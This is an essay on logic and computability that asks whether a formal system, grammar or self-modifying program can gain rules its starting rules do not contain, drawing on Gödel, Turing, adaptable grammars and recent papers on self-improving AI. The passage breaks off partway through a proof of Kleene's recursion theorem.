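# Can a formal system extend its own grammar from within? Underivable rules, the regress of levels, and self-improving AI

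## Formal systems, levels, and the argument that no system can outgrow its rules

A formal system is a finite description of symbols and rules, exact enough that a machine can check every step. Logicians introduced such systems to make mathematical proof precise. Computer programs are similar, since each is a finite set of instructions that a machine carries out without judgment. Some of these systems can change the rules they run on. Logicians and philosophers have long asked whether such a system can reach rules that its starting rules did not already contain, and engineers now face the same question with AI systems that modify their own design. Some argue that it cannot, because a system yields only what its rules yield, so anything really new must come from outside. This argument is hard to assess because it relies on words such as "follows" and "outside" that have more than one meaning.

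### A formal system in miniature

Consider a system with three symbols: a stroke (I), a plus sign and an equals sign. Its formation rule settles which strings count as formulas. A formula is a block of one or more strokes, then a plus sign, a second block, an equals sign and a third block. By this rule I+I=II is a formula and so is I+I=III, while +=II is not. The system has one axiom, a formula it starts from, namely I+I=II. It also has two inference rules, which lead from formulas already reached to further ones:

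- Rule A: from x+y=z, infer xI+y=zI.
- Rule B: from x+y=z, infer x+yI=zI.

The letters x, y and z stand for any blocks of strokes. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from an earlier formula by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a derivation. Applying Rule A to the axiom gives II+I=III. Applying Rule B to that gives II+II=IIII, and applying it again gives II+III=IIIII. The theorems are the correct sums of positive whole numbers.

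Formation rules determine which strings are formulas, and axioms and inference rules determine which formulas are theorems. "Grammar" in the narrow sense means only the formation rules. When people ask whether a system can extend its own grammar, they are using the word in the wide sense, which covers all the system's rules. Adding a second axiom to the toy system would change which formulas are theorems but not which strings are formulas. II×III=IIIIII is not a formula of that system, so it cannot be a theorem until someone adds the sign × and a formation rule for it.

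Larger systems follow the same plan. Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a string is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A system can meet this requirement even with infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has one induction axiom for every suitable formula, but a single finite template describes them all.

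### Object level and meta-level

I+I=III is not a theorem of the toy system, but no derivation in the system shows this, because derivations only produce theorems. Proving it requires reasoning about the system as a whole. The axiom has two strokes on each side of the equals sign, and both rules add one stroke to each side, so every theorem has the same number of strokes on both sides, whereas I+I=III has two on the left and three on the right.

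That reasoning belongs to the meta-level, the standpoint from which one describes, judges or changes a system. The strings and derivations belong to the object level. Even the letters x, y and z in the two rules are meta-level notation, since the system itself has only three symbols. The sign ⊢ is also meta-level notation. Logicians write "F ⊢ A" when formula A has a derivation in system F.

One can turn the meta-level reasoning into a second formal system and then describe that system from a third standpoint. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) points out that legal systems have similar levels, with rules for changing other rules and higher rules for changing those. The philosopher Peter Suber studied what happens when a rule serves as the authority for its own amendment, which he called the paradox of self-amendment. As part of this work, he devised Nomic,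 a game in which changing the rules is a move and whose first rule requires players to obey the rules. Programs can do something similar, at least at one level. In the computer game Baba Is You, the player solves puzzles by changing the rules.

### What machines can decide, list and imitate

A set is computable if some program always halts and correctly determines whether a given item belongs to it. A set is computably enumerable if some program lists its members, perhaps without end. The theorems of the toy system form a computable set, because a program can count the strokes. The theorems of any formal system are at least computably enumerable, because a program can run through all finite lists of formulas, check whether each is a derivation, and print the last line of those that are.

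A program that lists a system's theorems will eventually list any given theorem, but if a formula is not a theorem, the program runs forever and we may never learn that from the list. The list is therefore not a decision procedure. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing a test for proofs, which every well-made system has, with a test for theorems, which systems strong enough for arithmetic usually lack. A set is computable exactly when one program can list its members and another can list everything else, since one can then run both and see which one lists a given item.

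In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave definitions of computability that proved to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis holds that they capture everything a mechanical method can compute. Turing's version used abstract machines that read and write symbols on a tape, each following a finite table of instructions. His 1936 paper, in a passage reproduced in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, also introduced the universal machine, which can compute whatever any such machine can compute. Given a description of another machine on its tape, it carries out that machine's instructions, much as a laptop runs downloaded software. The universal machine therefore treats the other machine's rules as data. Changing the description on the tape changes what the universal machine does next, without changing its own table.

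### How arithmetic can express facts about its own rules

Gödel found a way to turn meta-level claims about strings into claims about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Gödel numbering works through an example. Each symbol gets a number: 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for the successor sign ′ and 5 for the equals sign. The string 0=0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into one number, one uses its entries as exponents of the first primes:

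2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so a code can also be turned back into its string. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the string 0′, the system's name for the number one. Derivations are sequences of formulas, so they can be coded in the same way.

Rules can also be expressed in arithmetic. Modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B", corresponds to a formula M(x, y, z) that is true exactly when x is the code of some formula A, y the code of A → B, and z the code of B. Another formula, Prf(x, y), holds when x is the code of a derivation of the formula with code y. A system F with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove every correct instance of Prf and refute every incorrect one. This does not extend to the provability formula Prov(y), which is true when Prf(x, y) holds for some x. A program can list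 the theorems, but in general no program can decide which formulas are theorems. The rules of F thus govern its derivations and are also the subject of some of its formulas, but proving a formula about a rule does not by itself change the rule.

Coding also makes it possible to build a sentence about itself. The construction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on the Diagonalization Lemma sets out in full, starts from any formula A(x) with one gap for a number. "Filling" a formula with n means putting the numeral for n into its gap. Filling is mechanical, so F has a formula S(x, y, z) which holds when z is the code of the result of filling formula number x with y. Now form a new formula:

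B(x): there is a y such that S(x, x, y) and A(y).

In words, B(x) holds when filling formula number x with its own number gives a formula whose code has the property A. But B(x) is itself a formula with one gap, so it has a code; call that code k. Fill B(x) with k and call the result D. By the definition of B, the sentence D holds when filling formula number k with k gives a formula whose code has the property A. Formula number k is B(x), and filling it with k gives D. So F can prove

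D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code of D. The sentence D is equivalent to the claim that D's own code has the property A, whatever property A was. There is no vicious circle in this, because D does not contain its own code. It contains the number k and a recipe that leads from k to the code. When A means "is not provable in F", the construction leads to Gödel's incompleteness theorems; when A means "is not true", it leads to Tarski's theorem on truth.

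A simpler, related argument applies to lists of programs. Suppose a program lists other programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which returns yes or no for every number. Let Q be the program that, given n, runs Pₙ on n and returns the opposite result. Q always returns a result, but it differs from each Pₙ on input n, so it is not on the list. Anyone who has the listing program can mechanically write Q and add it to the list, but the same construction then produces a program missing from the longer list. Logicians call Q the negated diagonal because it reverses the diagonal entries of the table in which row n holds the results of Pₙ.

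### The closure argument

With these terms in place, the argument that no system can outgrow its rules runs as follows:

1. Everything a system produces follows from its present rules.
2. A rule is genuinely new to the system only if it does not follow from those rules.
3. So a genuinely new rule must come from outside the system.
4. If the outside source follows rules, it is a system too, and steps 1 to 3 apply to it.
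5. So either the levels never end, or some source of rules is not itself governed by rules.

The numbered version is a reconstruction, and "closure argument" is not an established name for it. An early version of its first step is Lady Lovelace's well-known objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared such a machine to a piano string that falls silent after the hammer strikes it. He then asked whether some machines might behave more like an atomic pile above critical size, in which one incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing.

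The fullest recent statement of the argument is Andreas Keller's November 2025 essay on the limits of formalization, part of the series *Creativistic Philosophy* on the website Against Professional Philosophy. Keller holds that what a formal theory can derive, or an algorithm calculate, is fixed from the start. "Formal systems cannot and do not develop", he writes, although someone can develop them from the outside. These claims cover steps 1 and 3. He illustrates step 4 with tourists at a viewpoint, who cannot see the viewpoint itself unless they climb to a higher one, which they then cannot see, and so on. He adds in a note that the restriction also applies to AI systems.

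Keller justifies step 3 by claiming that an algorithm cannot produce a reference to itself as a whole. If it could, he argues, it could construct its own negated diagonal and extend itself by the result. He takes this point from the preprint *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (Ammon, 2016), which claims that a program of the relevant kind "cannot refer to itself".

This claim is false as stated. The formula Prov describes all of F, including its axioms and rules, in F's own language, and the diagonal construction gives a sentence about its own code. Programs can also describe themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), also a preprint, describes how a finite system that receives none of its own code from outside can store a description of itself and the machinery to decode and expand that description.

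Ammon's underlying mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose a program that lists always-answering programs does obtain its own text, constructs the negated diagonal Q of its own list, and prints Q as item m. Given the input m, Q has to run item m on m and reverse the answer. Item m is Q, so Q calls itself endlessly and never answers. The program can refer to itself without trouble, but its list no longer contains only programs that always answer. A listing program therefore cannot include its own diagonal and stay correct. This limits what the program can correctly list, but leaves open whether it can inspect or rewrite itself. To get around the limit, Ammon proposes that physically perceiving an existing program can trigger the diagonal operation on it. One of his examples of perception is a camera connected to a computer, so the "outside" in step 3 could be another piece of equipment.

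In the next instalment of Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025), published in December, Keller adopts what he calls the Creativity Hypothesis, which holds that human beings can break out of any formal scheme, so no exact description of human thinking is complete. This takes the second way out in step 5, with people as the source of rules that no rules govern. Keller says that this is a hypothesis and that the rest of the series presupposes it. As evidence, he says that attempts to turn the humanities and social sciences into exact sciences have failed or worked only in part. This is weak support, because one would expect the same failures if human behaviour followed rules too numerous and tangled for anyone to write down.

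A second text, Dean Rickles's *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, asserts step 4 more directly, though in passing. Rickles, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, takes the word "jootsing" from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined it for "jumping out of the system". He writes in his introduction that people make new games by rewriting the rules they find themselves in. He thinks AI appears unable to do this unless someone programs it to alter its rules under a deeper system of rules, which will then constrain it instead. He suggests that an "act of will" starts the human jump, and that this act presumably lies outside the system the person leaves.

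Rickles gives no argument for the remark about AI and declines to debate whether machines could be conscious or have free will. His main thesis is that no knower can know a totality that includes the knower, because the part doing the knowing is always left out. He applies that limit to both humans and any conscious machine, which is hard to reconcile with Keller's exemption for people. He also says that attempts to get around the limit end in an infinite regress or a loop. Step 5 as stated omits the loop, which the argument would have to rule out.

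Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, an unreviewed draft, presents versions of steps 1 and 4 as theorems. Buono claims that no finite syntactic system can derive a certain proposition about its own limits, that adding rules only creates a new proposition of the same kind, and that all this holds for AI. The proofs contain serious errors. Buono defines derivability as decidable because a program can enumerate all derivations, which is the confusion between listing and deciding that Suber warns about. A later proof assumes that a finite system cannot represent itself because this would require an infinite hierarchy of levels, but Gödel coding does it with finite numbers, and Buono relies on that coding elsewhere in the draft. The part that holds up is the known result that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, as does every consistent extension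 that is still a formal system. That result is about which sentences have proofs, so it does not settle where new rules come from.

Not everyone accepts step 3. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a preprint, starts from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The preprint proposes a system that represents its meta-level in its own language and chooses among possible successors partly through commitments unsupported by proof. One could reply that if a program computes those commitments, they still follow from the program. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether "follows" in step 1 means "has a proof from the axioms" or "results from running the rules", since a system could go beyond its own proofs and still do only what its program determines.

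Grammars and programs that rewrite themselves challenge step 1, because the rules at the end of a run may differ from those at the start. Step 2 depends on what counts as a new rule and on what it means for a rule, rather than a formula, to follow from others. Step 3 raises separate questions for languages and theories, namely whether a language can come to express more than it could before and whether a theory can come to prove more. The regress in steps 4 and 5 depends on the claim that every rule needs a rule above it, and the final appeal to a source without rules depends on what, if anything, has to come from outside. For AI, step 3 becomes the question of whether a system can certify its own successor, and Rickles's remark about deeper rules can be checked against what existing self-modifying systems change and what they keep fixed.

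## What counts as a new rule

In step 2 of the closure argument, a rule is new to a system only if it does not follow from the system's existing rules. Logicians have several exact definitions of "follow", and whether a rule passes this test depends on which one we use. We can compare these definitions by ordering the possible additions to a system from weakest to strongest, from abbreviations to vocabulary that defines what the system could not define before.

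Most of the examples below use the E-system, which is even smaller than the stroke system. Its formulas are E(0), E(1), E(2) and so on. It has one axiom, E(0), and one rule: from E(n), infer E(n+2). Its theorems are therefore the formulas E(n) where n is even.

### Additions that prove nothing new

An abbreviation is a new way of writing something that the system can already write. In a formal theory, it is usually a new symbol with an axiom that defines it. For example, a theory of addition might gain the sign ≤, with an axiom stating that x ≤ y holds exactly when x + z = y for some z. Every formula containing ≤ can then be translated into one without it, and so can every proof.

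A rule is derivable if the existing rules lead from its premises, taken as temporary axioms, to its conclusion. Derivable rules save steps. For example, "From E(n), infer E(n+4)" is derivable in the E-system because two uses of the existing rule have the same effect. Grabmayer (2009), in *From Abstract Rewriting Systems to Abstract Proof Systems*, calls the derivation that replaces a use of such a rule a mimicking derivation. Replacing each use in turn removes the rule from a proof.

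A rule is admissible if adding it to the system produces no new theorems. Equivalently, whenever its premises are theorems, its conclusion is already a theorem. Every derivable rule is admissible, but not every admissible rule is derivable. An example is the step-down rule in the E-system, which allows E(n) to be inferred from E(n+2). The rule is admissible because E(n+2) can only be derived from E(n), so if E(n+2) is a theorem, E(n) must already be one. It is not derivable because, for instance, E(1) cannot be derived even with E(3) as a temporary axiom. The existing rule leads from E(3) only to E(5), E(7) and so on, and the axiom E(0) still leads only to even numbers.

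If we add E(3) to the system as a permanent axiom, the enlarged system can prove E(1) only with the step-down rule. The rule now adds a theorem, so it is no longer admissible. *Hypothetical and General Judgments*, a chapter from a textbook on programming languages, gives a similar example with even and odd numbers and points out that admissibility depends on which rules are absent as well as on which are present. Derivability is more stable, because adding rules does not invalidate existing derivations.

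Grabmayer states that a rule is derivable if and only if it is admissible in every extension of the system. The forward direction follows from the stability of derivability. For the converse, if a rule is not derivable, then in at least one case its conclusion cannot be derived from its premises. If we add those premises as axioms, the conclusion is still not a theorem, but adding the rule makes it a theorem, so the rule is not admissible in that extension. In the example above, E(3) was such a premise.

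In classical propositional logic, every admissible rule is derivable. *Hereditarily Structurally Complete Superintuitionistic Deductive Systems* (2016) contrasts this with intuitionistic logic, which accepts "B or C" only given a proof of one of the two. Harrop's rule, which leads from "if not A, then B or C" to "either B follows from not-A, or C follows from not-A", is admissible there but not derivable. *Admissibility in Positive Logics* (2016) reports Vladimir Rybakov's result that no finite list of admissible rules of intuitionistic logic suffices to derive the rest. A system with finitely many rules can therefore have an inexhaustible supply of underivable rules that leave its theorems unchanged. Adding these rules changes what follows from assumptions, which *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) counts as a change of logic.

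A conservative extension can also introduce new vocabulary, as long as it proves no new formula in the old vocabulary. For example, one can add formulas O(0), O(1) and so on to the E-system, with the rule "from E(n), infer O(n+1)". The enlarged system proves O(1), O(3) and O(5), but nothing new about E. Adding the rule "from O(n), infer E(n)" would make the extension non-conservative, because the system would then prove E(1).

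In standard logics, a conservative extension cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent. A contradiction in these logics proves every formula, so an inconsistent extension would prove formulas in the old vocabulary that the original theory did not, and would therefore not be conservative.

### Additions that prove or define more

The next addition in the order lets the system prove new theorems in the old vocabulary, as the axiom E(3) does for the E-system. The best-known examples in arithmetic are consistency statements and reflection principles, which assert that what a theory proves is true.

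The last is an extension that can define something no formula of the old language could. For example, one language for the whole numbers has only 0 and the successor operation, which leads from each number to the next. In this language, a formula with one free variable, x, can define only a finite set of numbers or all numbers except a finite set, so it cannot define the even numbers. Once the language has a plus sign, the formula "there is a y such that y + y = x" defines them.

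The additions can no longer be ranked in a single order from weaker to stronger. The standard axioms for 0 and successor already prove or disprove every sentence in that vocabulary, so adding correct axioms for addition lets us define more but proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Conversely, the axiom E(3) adds theorems but no vocabulary.

*Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) adds a truth predicate to Peano arithmetic, with axioms such as "a sentence 'A and B' is true exactly when A is true and B is true". Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so the predicate adds expressive power. The paper nevertheless proves that the extension is conservative. But if one also allows induction on formulas that contain the truth predicate, the theory proves that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, and from this it can derive arithmetical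 sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Whether new vocabulary leads to new theorems therefore depends partly on which of the old rules apply to it.

### Why a logically idle addition can matter

Deriving E(2048) from the E-system's axiom takes 1,024 steps with the original rule, but derivable rules make this much shorter. Two uses of the original rule justify a rule that adds 4, two uses of that rule justify one that adds 8, and after ten such doublings there is a rule that adds 2,048. The doublings take twenty steps, and one more step leads from E(0) to E(2048). A reasoner limited to a thousand steps can therefore reach E(2048) only by using derived rules, although these rules don't change which theorems the system has.

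Lemmas in ordinary mathematics have a similar effect. The rule that permits them, called cut, lets one prove an intermediate claim A, use A as an assumption in a second proof, and then drop A from the final statement. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to convert any proof with cuts into one without them in his sequent calculi for classical and intuitionistic logic. Cut is therefore admissible in the system without it, but it is not derivable there, because no other rule can drop an intermediate claim. For example, when p and q are simple statements, the remaining rules do not lead from "p" and "q follows from p" to "q".

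Removing cuts can make a proof much longer. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, cites results by Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showing that if a proof with cuts has size n, no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, limits the size of the proof without them. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) gives a milder example. It describes a sequence of statements for which the shortest cut-free proof of the nth is longer than 2ⁿ, while a proof with cuts needs length at most an + b, where a and b are constants. At n = 100, the cut-free proof is longer than 10³⁰. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the lemmas by analysing the cut-free proof, so useful lemmas can at least sometimes be chosen mechanically.

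AI systems do not yet seem to choose lemmas as well as people do. Aryal compared 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs with mathlib, a large library written mainly by people. Both use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For each proof, Aryal estimated how much length could be saved by writing every repeated part only once, and how much of that saving the proof achieved. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, against 73% for mathlib. Among proofs that called no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Part of the gap may be due to editing, since mathlib's contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them.

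Conservative extensions can also shorten proofs, but how much varies widely. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) gives two examples. The theory ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic and proves no new arithmetical sentences, but some of its proofs are shorter by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. WKL₀, a conservative extension of the weaker theory RCA₀, shortens proofs by at most a polynomial factor.

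These savings make no difference to a reasoner with unlimited time, but a person or machine with limited time can use only theorems with short enough proofs. A conservative extension may make more theorems usable by shortening their proofs. If the old theory proved no false claims in its own vocabulary, the extension proves none in that vocabulary either. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* discusses shorter proofs as a way to judge the usefulness of the "ideal" methods that David Hilbert hoped to justify by finite reasoning.

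Extensions that prove new theorems can shorten the proofs of old ones even more. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. First-order arithmetic makes general statements about numbers, second-order arithmetic also makes them about sets of numbers, and each higher order adds a further kind of set. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states the theorem for sentences provable in arithmetic of a given order. No computable function of the length of such a sentence's shortest proof at the next order gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof at the given order. Gödel measured length in steps and never published a proof. Andrzej Mostowski, and later Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, proved versions that count symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps.

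Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's result covers many more theories, and its proof is short. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, let α be a sentence that T does not prove, and let T + α be the stronger theory that adds α as an axiom. Suppose that some computable function limited how much longer proofs in T could be than proofs in T + α. For any sentence β, "α or β" has an easy proof in T + α, and one can compute its length. The function would then limit how long a proof of "α or β" in T could need to be, so a finite search would settle whether T proves it. But T proves "α or β" exactly when T together with "not α" proves β. The search would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of T together with "not α", and no program can do this for a consistent theory with so much arithmetic. So no such function exists, and any axiom that T could not prove also shortens the proofs of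 some sentences it could prove, by more than any computable bound. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of the theorem.

Later, in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought it possible that the time needed would grow only in proportion to n or n². In that case, he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, "except for the setting up of axioms". His exception concerns additions that let a system prove something new. Even very fast proof search within a fixed system would not supply them.

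### How to prove that a rule is underivable

Failing to find a derivation does not show that none exists. Grabmayer recalls facing this problem in his doctoral work, when he had found procedures for eliminating certain rules from proofs but did not know whether he had missed an easy way to derive them. In nearly all the relevant cases he later proved that the rules were admissible but not derivable.

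One way to prove underivability is to find an invariant, a property that the axioms have and the rules preserve but the target formula lacks. The stroke count in the previous section was an example. Another comes from Hofstadter's MIU system, which Matos (2000), in *On the number of lines of theorems in the formal system MIU*, uses to study proof length. Its formulas are strings of the letters M, I and U, and its only axiom is MI. Its four rules are:

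- Add U to a string that ends in I.
- Double everything after the initial M.
- Replace III with U.
- Delete UU.

Counting the letter I in each string shows that MU is not a theorem. The axiom contains one I. The doubling rule doubles the count, the replacement rule reduces it by three, and the other two rules leave it unchanged. Doubling a number that is not a multiple of three, or subtracting three from it, never produces a multiple of three. MU contains no I, and zero is a multiple of three, so no derivation can end in MU.

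A second method is to find a model, which is an interpretation of the symbols. The axioms and the new rule's premises must be true in the model, the existing rules must preserve truth, and the new rule's conclusion must be false. For the step-down rule, read E(n) as "n is not 1". The axiom E(0) is then true, and the existing rule preserves truth because n+2 is never 1. Since E(3) is true and E(1) is false, no derivation leads from E(3) to E(1). Truth in this model is itself an invariant. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a suitable model exists whenever a conclusion does not follow. No general procedure can always determine whether one exists.

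An invariant only shows what a particular set of rules cannot derive. Adding MIII to the MIU system as an axiom lets the third rule produce MU at once. Buono's claim that extending a system never ends its incompleteness relies on new rules always leaving new invariants, but invariants alone do not support it. Presburger arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language, so a series of consistent extensions in that language ends once it reaches this theory. Gödel's construction does give an endless series for theories with enough arithmetic.

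### Underivable rules and unreachable rules

A rule is underivable only relative to a particular set of rules, so underivability does not limit what a machine can write down. A simple program that lists all finite strings will eventually print any rule that has a finite description, including the step-down rule and the axiom E(3). It will also print many useless or false additions, so the difficulty is choosing which to adopt.

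A program can do some of this choosing too. By following its own instructions, it could check the argument above that the step-down rule is admissible in the E-system, and then adopt the rule, which the E-system cannot derive. A defender of the closure argument might reply that the real system is the whole program, and that the new rule follows from its instructions. But the closure argument works only if "follow" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means "derive", the rule is new but did not have to come from outside. If it also covers whatever results from the program's instructions, the rule is not new under step 2.

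Some tasks are beyond any program, but they are all infinite. For example, no program can list all and only the true sentences of arithmetic, though for any finite set of those sentences, some program prints exactly that set. The limit therefore applies to an unending supply of correct additions to the rules, not to any single rule.

Recent papers often leave the intended sense of "new" open. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* requires each extension of a system to add "genuinely new discriminations" and not just relabel earlier structure. This rules out abbreviations, but it does not settle whether a conservative extension would count. An addition can be new in at least five senses:

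- The existing rules do not derive it, so it changes what follows from at least some assumptions.
- It proves a sentence in the old vocabulary that the system could not prove before. This is the relevant sense when asking whether a theory can grow stronger.
- It defines something that the old language could not define, whether or not any new theorems follow.
- It brings a theorem within reach of a reasoner with limited time, which even a derivable rule can do.
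- The program that runs the system would never have produced it without further input.

Only the last of these implies that the addition came from outside, and whether it applies depends on the program and on what counts as input.

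## Grammars and programs that rewrite themselves

In many programming languages, a programmer must declare a name before using it, so a line that is ill formed at the top of a program may be well formed further down. *Survey of Grammar Models* (Shutt, 1996) describes a declaration as adding a new construct to the language, and calls a grammar adaptable if it provides for explicit changes to its own rules. Adaptable grammars directly test step 1 of the closure argument, which holds that everything a system produces follows from its present rules.

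### A grammar that gains rules as it reads

A context-free grammar consists of rules for replacing placeholders, such as Program or Name, with strings. Each rule replaces a single placeholder, whatever stands around it. Here is such a grammar for a tiny programming language whose names are strings of a's and b's:

- Program → Line, or Line Program
- Line → new Name; or print Id;
- Name → a, or b, or a Name, or b Name

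Nothing here replaces the placeholder Id, which stands for a name in use. As it stands, the grammar therefore generates only lists of declarations, such as "new ab; new b;". Now add one instruction: after reading a line "new x;", add the rule Id → x. With this instruction, "new ab; print ab;" parses as follows:

1. Program becomes Line Program. Line becomes "new Name;", and Name becomes a Name and then ab. This accounts for "new ab;".
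2. The instruction adds the rule Id → ab to the grammar.
3. The remaining Program becomes Line, Line becomes "print Id;", and the new rule turns Id into ab.

The string "new ab; print ba;" fails at the third step, because the only rule for Id gives ab.

No context-free grammar generates this language. The programs with just one declaration followed by one print line all have the form "new w; print w;", with the same name twice. If the whole language were context-free, this part of it would be too, because the strings in a context-free language that fit a simple pattern, such as one declaration followed by one print line, also form a context-free language. By the pumping lemma, a standard theorem about context-free languages, there would then be some number p such that every program in this part with at least p symbols contains a stretch of at most p symbols with one or two blocks in it that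 can be repeated together. However many times we repeated them, the result would still be a program in this part.

Let the name w be p a's followed by p b's. The blocks cannot include "new", "print" or a semicolon, since repeating the blocks would then produce one too many of these, so they contain only letters from the names. If the letters all come from one name, repeating the blocks lengthens that name and not the other. If they come from both, they must be b's from the end of the first name and a's from the start of the second, because the stretch containing the blocks is too short to reach further. Repeating the blocks then adds b's to the first name and a's to the second. In each case the names no longer match, so the language is not context-free.

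A single instruction for adding rules thus lets the grammar do what no fixed context-free grammar can. If "present rules" in step 1 means the context-free rules listed at the start, step 1 is false. A defender of step 1 can reply that the instruction was also there at the start and never changes. The instruction supplies the form of every later rule, and the program text supplies the name.

Henning Christiansen argues in *A survey of adaptable grammars* that this approach removes some of the often complicated side conditions that language designers would otherwise attach to a context-free grammar. In his own model, each placeholder carries a grammar with it, and whatever replaces the placeholder must come from that grammar. A declaration inside a block of code changes only the grammars carried within that block, so the declared name can't be used after the block ends. Shutt contrasts this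 with models that keep one changing set of rules for the whole parse, where designers must know the order in which the parser will make its decisions. *A Grammatical View of Language Evolution* reports that Christiansen's grammars also capture standard non-context-free patterns from natural languages, such as reduplication, in which a word or part of a word occurs twice.

### Where the extra power stops

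Many adaptable grammars start from formalisms that are already powerful, which makes it hard to tell how much self-modification adds. Its effect is easier to isolate in finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Its current state is its only memory, so it is even weaker than a context-free grammar.

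A finite automaton has to grow to gain power, because switching its existing transitions on and off adds none. With ten states and twenty possible transitions, for example, there are 2²⁰ possible transition tables and about 10.5 million combinations of table and state. An ordinary finite automaton with one state for each combination can do the same computation.

*Self-Modifying Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Shutt, 1995) describes finite automata in which taking a transition can add new transitions and states. It proves that these automata can accept every computably enumerable language, which means every language a Turing machine can accept. In the construction, a path of transitions represents a Turing machine's tape, head position and state at one moment. As the automaton follows this path, each transition adds transitions to another path, which represents the next moment. The automaton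 can reach its accepting state exactly when the Turing machine halts. It never deletes a transition, and each action adds transitions from a fixed, finite template, so very simple changes to the rules are enough to simulate a Turing machine.

They also proved that these automata are no more powerful than Turing machines if there are finitely many kinds of modification and a program can compute the effect of each. A Turing machine can simulate such an automaton by keeping its current transitions on the tape, updating them at each step and trying every possible run.

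Without those restrictions, an automaton of this type exists for every language, including languages that no program can list. In the proof, the function that adds transitions depends on the string read so far. It adds a transition to the accepting state exactly when the next symbol would complete a string in the language. The function therefore already encodes which strings belong to the language, much like an oracle, and the rewriting only transfers that information to the automaton's transitions.

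In *Recursive Adaptable Grammars*, Shutt (1996) reached a similar result for grammars. His model includes a function that assigns rules to expressions, and the general definition allows this function to be uncomputable. For a grammar to be "well-behaved", he requires that a Turing machine can compute the function and can decide whether two expressions are identical. A Turing machine can then check every derivation step, and so can list everything the grammar generates. Every Turing machine also has a well-behaved grammar that generates the language it accepts, so well-behaved grammars are exactly as powerful as Turing machines.

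### One fixed program behind the changing rules

The argument for this ceiling applies to any program that rewrites itself:

1. At any moment, one can write down the system's whole situation as a single string, which contains its current rules, its data and the place it has reached in carrying them out.
2. Something carries out the rules, such as a processor or an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and performs them. It turns each situation into the next mechanically, so some program, call it Step, can compute the new string from the old one.
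3. Now write a program that starts from the first string and applies Step again and again. When the system changes one of its rules, Step changes the part of the string that holds the rules, but the text of Step stays the same.
4. At the start, the string describes the original system's situation, and each application of Step keeps the two in agreement. The new program therefore produces the same output as the original system.

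A self-modifying program together with its interpreter is thus equivalent to one fixed program whose data include the changing rules. If the original system receives input as it runs, the fixed program needs the same input.

The argument also answers Gödel's objection to Turing, which Ammon quotes. Turing had assumed that a person computing has only finitely many states of mind. Gödel replied that the mind keeps developing, so the number of distinguishable states may grow towards infinity. But growth alone does not let a system compute more than a Turing machine can. Rubinstein and Shutt's automata can create states without limit, yet a Turing machine with a fixed table can still imitate them by recording those states on its tape. To exceed Turing machines, the growth would have to follow no computable method, and Gödel gives no example of such growth in his remark.

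The simulation argument supports step 1 if "follows" means "results from running the rules". A fixed program could produce the same output as any program that rewrites its own rules. But the later rules cannot always be found by reading the starting text, because no general procedure can tell from that text whether the system will ever adopt a given rule. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M and adds the rule Id → z if M halts. A procedure that could always predict which rules a program will adopt would therefore determine whether M halts, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every M.

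The fixed program also puts few limits on what the rules can become. A universal machine can interpret any program, so the same transition table can run a chess program, a theorem prover or a grammar with a million added rules. All of these follow from fixed rules, but the starting data and any later input determine which one runs.

### Programs that use their own text

Keller's November 2025 essay on Against Professional Philosophy, described earlier, claims that an algorithm cannot change itself because it cannot refer to itself as a whole. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, contradicts this. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a program text and an input x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

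e(x) = f(e, x),

where the e on the right is the full text of the program. If f gives no answer, neither does e. One can therefore write a program as though it had been handed a copy of its own text.

The proof works like the diagonal construction for sentences. Let B be the following program text, which has one gap:

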